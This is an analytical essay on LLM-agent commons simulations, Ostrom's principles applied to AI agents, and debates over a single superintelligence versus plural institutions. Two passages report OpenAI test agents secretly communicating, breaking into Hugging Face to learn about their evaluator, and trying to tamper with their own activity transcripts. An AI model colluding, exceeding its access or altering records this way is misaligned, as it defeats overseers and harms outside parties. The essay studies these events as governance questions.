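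The agents can therefore each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they each catch 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, too little for a third catch of that size. The fishery collapses when the stock drops below 5 tons, and a run counts as a success if it lasts 12 months. In the other two scenarios, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river they pollute, but the arithmetic is the same.

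Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each scenario. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3 per cent (8 of 15 runs), followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo at 40 per cent, Qwen-110B at 20 per cent and GPT-4 at 6.7 per cent. Most of the others had no successful runs. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the figures, which date from 2024, are not a guide to what agents can do now.

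When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four most successful models from talking, overuse of the resource rose by 22 per cent. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner found something similar with human volunteers, who overused a shared account much less once they could talk. But the reasons may differ. The volunteers were tempted to break promises, and talking made them more likely to keep them. Many of the models could not work out a sustainable catch. Even the best managed it only about 30 per cent of the time when choosing alone, so part of the benefit of talking may have been help with the arithmetic.

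A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The sentence was meant to encourage moral reasoning ("what if everybody did that?"), but it also gave agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to calculate.

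GovSim contains few of the institutions that Ostrom studied. Its agents can talk and see what the others caught, but they cannot fine or exclude anyone, or pass a binding rule. When a greedy newcomer joined four established agents, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent. In one of the better runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The agents are also less separate than five human fishers would be because, as a 2025 *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* explains, all five are instances of the same model. They may agree partly because they reason alike.

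### Elections, punishments and laws

Later simulations added institutions to the commons. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents punish each other, propose norms and vote on them. Groups instructed to be altruistic sometimes harvested too little and starved, so a shared wish to conserve the resource was not enough. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) changed GovSim, where agents are equals, by giving one agent the formal right to take everything left in the pool.

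Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. In each cycle, candidates write plans for managing the resource and the other agents vote for one. The winning plan guides the agents without binding them. Elected leadership raised average survival time by 128.6 per cent and a measure of group welfare by 55.4 per cent across several strong models.

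Faulkner and colleagues compare their design with Ostrom's principles because agents help to set policy and can settle conflicts through discussion. The design differs from Ostrom's principles on monitoring. Neighbours could see the water in the irrigation ditches she described, but here only the leader sees how much each agent took immediately after a harvest, and the leader may lie about it. Rivals can expose the lie in later cycles, when the earlier figures become available, and vote for somebody else.

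*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) has the simulation that best represents users making their own rules. Agents write laws as short programs, and a checker tries each one on a copy of the lake and reports its effects. If a majority votes for the law, it applies in every later round. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove a member. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two small versions of GPT-5.4.

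Each of the five agents in this fishery needs 7 units of fish a round, or 35 in total. When the lake could supply 50, no agent starved in 21 of 40 runs without laws and in 30 of 40 runs with them. This result is encouraging but inconclusive, because after a correction for the study's six comparisons, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round, so no rule for sharing the catch can feed five agents, though a full lake could still feed four. Without laws, no group avoided starvation, and with them 1 group in 40 did. The agents often proposed laws to remove members, but majorities passed only 3.4 per cent of these proposals. When a bill's preview listed the agents to be removed, it usually listed at least two, often including the bill's author. Giving the group a treasury of 100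 units raised the number of successful runs to 11 out of 40, because the agents could vote to share it. Letting them reason at greater length also produced 11 successes, all of which involved removing an agent.

These results fit Ostrom's warning that self-government is not a remedy for everything, but the votes also depended heavily on wording. Under severe scarcity, agents approved their own removal in 91 per cent of votes when an added sentence appealed to their duty to the community, and in 2.5 per cent when it told them to pursue their own interest. Rehm also took one law from an earlier run and changed when the removal it required would take effect. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named an immediate victim, and 55 per cent when the removal lay in the future and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case described the removal in their own words, so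 they had not overlooked it.

People are sensitive to wording too, but an employer cannot make an irrigator willing to give up her land by adding a sentence to her instructions. A company that controlled the agents' prompts could decide the vote before it took place. The simulations can show how particular models behave under particular rules, but they cannot show that a vote among agents gives rules the acceptance that Ostrom found in communities whose members had chosen for themselves.

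### The eight principles for agents that can be copied

Applying Ostrom's eight design principles to AI agents requires deciding who the members are. People who adapt the principles often skip this decision and change what the principles are about. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives an AI counterpart for each principle. His version of clear boundaries separates the responsibilities of people from those of AI systems, whereas Ostrom's principle is about who may use a resource.

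*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) makes a larger change by turning the principles into a score for each action of a simulated agent:

score = Σ *ω*ₘ *f*(*c*ₘ) − Σ *ρ*ₘ *p*ₘ

Here *c*ₘ is how well the action complies with principle *m*, *f* converts compliance into a benefit, *p*ₘ is the probability of a penalty, and *ω*ₘ and *ρ*ₘ are weights. But the principles describe institutions, not actions. An agent can comply with a catch limit, but not with the principle that penalties should start small, because that principle applies to whoever sets the penalties.

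To see what the principles might mean in practice, suppose five travel companies run ten booking agents each, and all the agents use a public timetable that can answer 1,000 requests a minute. The timetable is a common-pool resource because anyone can connect and each request leaves less capacity for other users. An equal division would allow 20 requests a minute per agent, or 200 per company.

Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, depends on counting companies rather than agents as members. *Governance by Design* (2026) interprets boundaries as a kind of citizenship for agents, but agents, unlike citizens, can be copied overnight. Suppose five companies run ten agents each, and 1,000 requests are divided equally among the agents. If one company increases its agents to 60, it gets 600 requests and each of its rivals gets 100. If the requests are divided equally among the companies instead,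 copying agents gains nothing, provided that somebody checks that the five company names belong to five separate companies. Törnberg (2026) likewise argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organizations, with records of what each agent did and which model it used.

The second principle, that rules should fit local conditions and benefits should be proportional to contributions, means the same for AI agents. The timetable can set lower request limits at rush hour and allow more requests from companies that pay more towards running it. Törnberg suggests a similar exchange for scientific journals that publish work by AI agents. The agents' operators would earn credits by providing adequate reviews and spend them when they submitted papers. Operators might produce many superficial reviews to earn credits, so he also proposes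 reviewing the reviews.

Ostrom's third principle gives users a say in the rules. The companies can negotiate a limit, but if every agent has a vote, the company with 60 copies has a majority. Agents could still contribute knowledge, for example by reporting that a limit causes failures at certain hours. It is much less clear that an agent's vote binds anyone, since the company can replace the agent the next day with one that has different instructions.

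Monitoring, the fourth principle, is easier for software agents than on an irrigation ditch because software can log every request. It is harder to ensure that monitors are users or answer to them, a requirement that had especially strong support in the field studies. Suppose an auditing agent misses 20 per cent of breaches. Three auditors with independent errors would together miss only 0.8 per cent, but three copies with the same blind spot would still miss 20 per cent. Törnberg therefore recommends that peer reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. The timetable's users could choose their auditors in the same way.

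Graduated sanctions, the fifth principle, require a record of past offences. Harré proposes sanctions ranging from mild correction to complete deactivation. A company can evade a record tied to an agent's name by renaming the agent, so that each offence counts as a first offence. If the record is tied to the company instead, the company could lose 5 per cent of its allowance under the timetable after one breach and 20 per cent after several. A small first penalty still makes sense, because a first breach may be a programming mistake that the company will want to fix.

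Ostrom's sixth principle, low-cost conflict resolution, also has a clear meaning when the agents belong to different companies, since an arbitrator can consult the logs. When two agents of the same company conflict, a manager can fix the problem by changing either agent's instructions instead of arbitrating.

The seventh principle, the users' right to organize, is the hardest to apply. Among companies, it would mean that outside authorities let them run their own scheme for sharing the timetable. But companies may also organize at other people's expense, so a group's ability to cooperate is not enough to justify leaving it alone. The same kind of agreement to limit output that conserves fish in a fishery raises prices when sellers make it in a market. A second *Institutional AI* paper (2026) uses the governance graph to deter agents from this kind of collusion in a simulated market.

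The case for letting agents organize themselves is weaker still. In July 2026, as Törnberg recounts, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorized way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about the system that was evaluating them. Ostrom's principle assumes users with a legitimate interest in governing themselves, and hardly anyone would conclude that OpenAI should have respected these agents' right to organize and make their own rules.

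Törnberg offers a partial solution based on Ostrom's distinction between levels of rules. Constitutional rules determine who has authority, collective-choice rules determine how a group makes its policies, and operational rules govern everyday conduct. People would keep control of the purposes and acceptable risks, and agents could decide how to pursue those purposes within the limits. This is sensible, but the agents' discretion would be delegated, and people could withdraw it at any time. New Mexico law, by contrast, gives an irrigation community a protected right.

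Under Ostrom's eighth principle, nested layers, agents can sit within companies, companies within the timetable scheme, and the scheme under a regulator. This works as long as the layers have some independence. If one company owned the timetable and ran all the agents, the layers would be departments of a single firm. This would be private ownership, one of several remedies that Garrett Hardin considered for an overused commons. The company could end the overuse by changing its agents' instructions, so it would have little need for Ostrom's principles, which she drew from people whose behavior no one could change so directly.

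## Whether the three theories count against a single optimizing intelligence

A company that controls every agent in a scheme can settle their conflicts by changing their instructions. Much of the appeal of a single superintelligence that works out what is best for everybody is that it could settle conflicts as conveniently on a larger scale. Opponents often make three claims together: that such an intelligence will not arise, that it would be bad if it did, and that building plural institutions would be better.

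These claims do not depend on each other. One person might expect a superintelligence within ten years, dread it, and doubt that any institution could restrain it. Another might think it impossible and regret that, because a wise planner could have prevented wars. The claim that it will not arise is a forecast about machines, so a theory of society can support it only by showing that any intelligence, including a machine's, must depend on society. The other two claims are partly about what people value, and the older theories are more useful there.

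### Doubts about general intelligence in 2021

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) makes versions of all three claims. The seven authors include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political philosopher Danielle Allen, Weyl, and the sociologist James Evans, who later helped propose institutional alignment. They found three commitments in the stated goals of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory: to match and surpass people, to build machines that work without people, and, as a practical result, to leave money and decisions to a few engineers.

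Their objection to building machines that compete with people is economic. A machine that is much worse than a person at some task replaces nobody, and one that is much better adds a lot to output. A machine that is about as good as a person replaces the worker and adds little, so human parity is the least useful level for research to aim for. They preferred projects such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because computers were already better than people at this and the results help medical researchers. A laboratory could answer that machines only pass through parity on the way to being much better.

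Siddarth and colleagues also called general intelligence a poorly defined goal and argued that intelligence belongs mainly to social and cultural systems. They rejected a common argument from computer science, based on the Church–Turing thesis, that one general machine can carry out any calculation that another can, because it holds only if time does not matter. When time is limited, one design may be far better than another at a given task, so a general intelligence might be possible but of little practical use.

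Progress since then has weakened these doubts. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from tasks that took a few seconds in 2023. By Anthropic's own count, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The language models doing this work can also discuss law or poetry, so generality has turned out to be quite useful. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that AI could surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally. This unevenness is roughly what we would expect from the argument about limited time.

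Siddarth and colleagues also argue that people's preferences are too complex to optimize. They cite research on university timetables and say that a full description of preferences over one term's courses would take more storage than all the computers on Earth have. This is not strong evidence against an optimizer, because students choose courses without ranking every possible timetable. A good adviser asks a few questions and suggests a timetable the student will like, and a machine could do the same.

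Siddarth and colleagues also claimed that AI concentrates power, which does not depend on the machines failing. They pointed out that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in a single year, through OpenAI, in a language model built by about 150 people. They calculated that Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had directed about as much investment per employee in 1975. More capable AI makes the concern about concentrated power more serious. Siddarth and colleagues described Soviet planners as knowing too little about local conditions to control what happened there. An AI planner that understood those conditions would give its owners more real power than Gosplan had.

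*How AI Fails Us* makes almost no use of the three theories in its case against a single optimizing intelligence. Its history of alternatives comes from computing and includes Norbert Wiener, J. C. R. Licklider (who funded the network that became the internet), Douglas Engelbart (who demonstrated the mouse and windows in 1968), Wikipedia, and Audrey Tang's work in Taiwan. Dewey appears only in a note and the list of sources, as a psychologist who traced people's ability to reason to social interaction. The paper never names Ostrom or Simmel, though it once calls the governance of projects such as Wikipedia polycentric.

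### The forecast of a social intelligence explosion

Evans and colleagues made a more definite forecast in their 2026 essay in *Science*. They consider the idea that one mind will raise itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge outside anyone's head. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy that his accounts helped to run.

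Language models learn from the written record of all this, so Evans and colleagues expect the next leap in intelligence to be social as well. They imagine one person directing many agents, one agent serving many people, and agents that copy themselves to divide a hard problem and combine the results. Eight billion people would deal with hundreds of billions of agents, and intelligence would grow "like a city".

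A simpler explanation for the historical pattern may be that people had to organize to solve bigger problems because nobody could enlarge a scribe's brain, copy him, or connect him directly to another scribe. A company can do all of these things with a machine. The historical cases all involve brains of limited size, so they are weak evidence about a machine without that limit.

The forecast is also compatible with a singleton. A thousand copies of an agent that divide a task among themselves form a society in Evans and colleagues' sense, even if one company owns them all. A singleton can have many parts, so a city of machines could develop under a single authority.

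### Societies of thought

Evans and colleagues also rely on experiments with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for signs of conversation in the chains of thought, such as questions with answers, changes of viewpoint, and disagreement. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought were 34.5 percentage points more likely than those of its ordinary counterpart to contain questions with answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain changes of viewpoint. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points.

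To test whether conversation improves the answers, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, while it played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, they can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers strengthened a pattern of activity that accompanies words like "Oh!" when they express surprise or realization in a conversation. This raised the share of 1,024 problems the model solved from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Reversing the pattern lowered it to 23.8 per cent.

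The intervention clearly improved accuracy, but the gain may not have come from a society. When Kim and colleagues strengthened a random conversational pattern, accuracy improved by only about 4 points more than with a random pattern of another kind. Most of the 28-point gain therefore came from something specific to surprise. The intervention also made the model check its results nearly six more times per problem, as a person working alone might do after saying "oh, that's wrong". Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits accounted for a little over a fifth of the effect. They call the rest a direct effect, which may or may not come from conversation.

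Kim and colleagues also used Gemini to count the voices in each chain of thought and describe their personalities. They first tested Gemini on transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names, and its counts correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but not that a chain of thought has speakers.

The training experiments are more persuasive. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct Countdown answers in the right format, with no reward for conversation. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and it asked questions and disagreed more often. In another experiment, they first trained some models to imitate conversations that reached the right answer, and others to imitate a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps of reward training, the conversation-trained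 Qwen model solved about 38 per cent of the problems, against 28 per cent for the single-voice one. After 150 steps, the equivalent Llama-3.2-3B models solved 40 and about 18 per cent. A Qwen model that had received no examples eventually caught up with the conversation-trained one, so for Qwen the conversations mainly sped up learning.

These models were small, and their tasks were arithmetic puzzles and spotting false political headlines. Kim and colleagues decline to decide whether a chain of thought is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion. Evans and colleagues are less cautious in their essay, writing that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage. James Evans co-wrote both works and *How AI Fails Us*, so by Weyl's statistical argument, agreement among them deserves less weight than agreement among works by strangers.

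If inner debate improves reasoning, pluralists face a difficulty, because a single system can supply its own critics. They can reply that debate has purposes other than accuracy. A judge who imagines both sides of a case may reach the right verdict, but the defendant still wants a lawyer who is independent of the judge and can appeal. The voices in a chain of thought share an owner and training, and none of them can resign or publish a dissent.

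### Self-improvement inside one company

Chan and colleagues argue that a rapid leap remains possible. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a commercial interest in the subject. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Better software alone could cause one, if AI systems did the research that produced better AI systems.

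Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves. If AI does all the research and better software increases the AI workforce in proportion, then *E* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less.

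Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

They acknowledge that these estimates are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values for *r* extends below 1. The historical data come from years when computing power also grew quickly, which may have made research look more productive than it was. Experiments may need more computing power as models grow, training runs take months, and some tasks may be hard to automate. An explosion is therefore far from certain, but the evidence doesn't justify Evans and colleagues' confidence that a single-mind version rests on wrong basic assumptions.

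The explosion that Chan and colleagues describe would not need a single mind. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of words) a day. If an AI needs 500,000 tokens to do a day's research, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers. They say this figure could be about ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. Such a workforce could divide up problems, criticize its own work and share results, so Evans and colleagues could call it a society, even though it would be inside one company. Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of the process, but in Chan and colleagues' model of full automation, progress can accelerate without any human researchers.

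### What the three theories can contribute

Simmel's theory explains how people become distinct from one another. It places no limit on how capable a machine can become, so it doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence will not arise. It might support an objection to living under one. Simmel thought modern associations leave people free because each involves only part of a person's life, whereas a planner that arranged someone's work, worship and friendships together would manage the whole. But a liberal planner could leave these alone and set only the tax rate. Simmel also feared that people would produce more culture than they could absorb, but billions of independent agents could produce as much excess as one system.

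Dewey gives a stronger reason to reject even a benevolent optimizer. Suppose an AI planner had governed the river valley from the start. It would have noticed that the dye works' pollution cost the people downstream more than it saved, and stopped it at once, without anyone needing a chemist, a newspaper or a campaign. Dewey would still object, because the people downstream would have had no part in judging the consequences or deciding what to do about them.

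Dewey argued, in part, that experts who rule without consulting the public make mistakes. A machine that could consult everybody might avoid many of them. Dewey also thought that people develop by helping to direct the groups they belong to. Improving the machine would not answer this second objection, but the objection relies on the ideal of life that Talisse thinks citizens can reasonably reject.

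Dewey's distrust of experts as a ruling class gives a less demanding reason to object to a single optimizer. People can't tell whether an optimizer is benevolent unless they can examine what it does. Chan and colleagues worry that people who take less part in AI research will lose the skills to find and fix problems, and they report that recent systems have become harder to oversee. A public that had left its affairs to a planner for thirty years might likewise not recognize a bad decision, or know how to manage if the planner broke down.

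None of this rules out an optimizer that advises people and leaves the decision to them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines remain uncertain about their goals and keep checking with people. Siddarth and colleagues discuss his proposal and suggest going further, because people are also unsure of their goals and learn about them from each other. A machine designed this way would have to leave room for public argument, much as Dewey's experts do when they supply facts and leave policy to others.

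Ostrom's case for self-government rests partly on local knowledge, which a capable AI might acquire. People who share an irrigation ditch in New Mexico know how much water each family needs in a drought. An AI with sensors in every field might estimate those needs more accurately, and could also forecast the rain.

The rest of her case concerns consent and monitoring. Better information about the trees would not have made villagers in Dhulikhel accept the municipality's ban on using the forest. The field studies also strongly linked success to monitors who answer to the users. AI cameras could monitor a ditch day and night, but that monitoring would be accountable to the ditch's users only if they controlled the cameras.

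An optimizer with enough force could do without its users' consent. If a locked gate opens only when it is a member's turn to irrigate, nobody can take too much water and nobody has to agree to the rule. Ostrom's findings undermine the argument that users need an outside ruler because they cannot govern themselves. They do not imply that the gate would fail, because no authority in her cases had such complete control. Anyone who objects to a working gate therefore needs a further reason, such as Dewey's.

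### Copies and competitors

Billions of agents may amount to only a few independent parties. By the formula in Weyl's statistical argument, a million copies whose errors correlate at 0.5 are together about as accurate as two independent judges, and another million would add almost no accuracy. An owner can reduce the correlation by giving the copies different information and roles, but can still change all of them at once. Copies may also work together when nobody wants them to. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be working in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, they also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

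Pluralists can answer by counting owners instead of agents, and by requiring roles that check each other to use different models. This only works if there are several independent developers, so it may depend more on competition law than on agent design.

Bostrom takes singletons seriously because competitors can destroy what they share, and having several developers brings back that danger. Suppose ten companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of releasing a system that does irreparable harm. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.6 per cent a year. Each company might prefer to test for longer, but would lose customers to any rival that did not. Chan and colleagues describe a similar danger between states, where a government that fears a rival will gain a decisive military lead could be tempted to strike first.

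Ostrom's work offers a reply, because the users in her cases restrained each other without a ruler. But their penalties could start small because a first offence did little harm. If a first offence could do irreparable harm, the companies would need inspections before each release and a body with the power to block it. A single developer would not necessarily be safer, because without rivals to expose its mistakes it might be ten times as careless as each of the ten companies.

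Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to include even a self-enforcing moral code, so this disagreement is smaller than it looks. If independent governments and companies set up rules that none of them could break, he might call the result a singleton and Ostrom might call it polycentric. Pluralists can accept such rules as long as the people living under them can change the rules and remove the officials who enforce them.

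### Reverse alignment

Weyl, Evans and White worked with a coalition of 23 people from research, government, industry and civil society on *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026), which proposes a "reverse alignment" that does not require anyone to settle these forecasts. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values, while reverse alignment means redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. Weyl, Evans and White argue that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in a society that was not ready for it.

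Weyl and colleagues expect three kinds of failure if institutions stay as they are. Firms may reorganize work faster than people can retrain, so that output grows without making most people more secure. AI may produce text and code faster than anyone can check them. Governments may become far more capable without becoming easier to challenge.

In discussing law, Weyl and colleagues focus on the limits that effort and expense place on power. Building a case against someone takes investigators' time, which helps to stop officials from pursuing every critic. If AI removes that limit, the executive gains power without any change in the law. They propose permanent records of AI-assisted government decisions, AI help for overloaded courts under human supervision, and public legal models that would let ordinary people contest a decision as quickly and cheaply as the state can make one. People could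 support these measures whether they expect a superintelligence next year or think it impossible.

The proposal is still pluralist. Weyl and colleagues want identity systems that let people prove their connections to many communities. This idea closely resembles Simmel's, although they do not name him, Dewey or Ostrom. They treat India's digital identity and payment system as both a success and a warning, because it helped give hundreds of millions of people access to banking, but some of the poorest people lost food rations and pensions when its biometric checks failed.

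Chan and colleagues recommend some similar measures despite their more alarming forecast. They want AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, and AI that citizens can use to detect and contest unlawful uses. They also propose outside auditors within AI companies and ways to pause automated research, both of which reverse alignment largely leaves out. By Weyl's principle of cooperation across diversity, agreement between two groups with such different expectations counts in favour of the measures they share.

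Reverse alignment needs time. Weyl and colleagues note that adapting to industrialization and electricity took decades of deliberate investment. On Chan and colleagues' central estimate, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so new institutions would have to be working before then. Weyl and colleagues also note that most of the "smart city" coalitions of about a decade ago struggled to deliver, and warn that experts from different fields often disagree about what problem they are trying to solve. They suggest placing technologists in government, civil servants in research laboratories and public-interest advocates in platform companies, so that each group can learn how the others see the problem.
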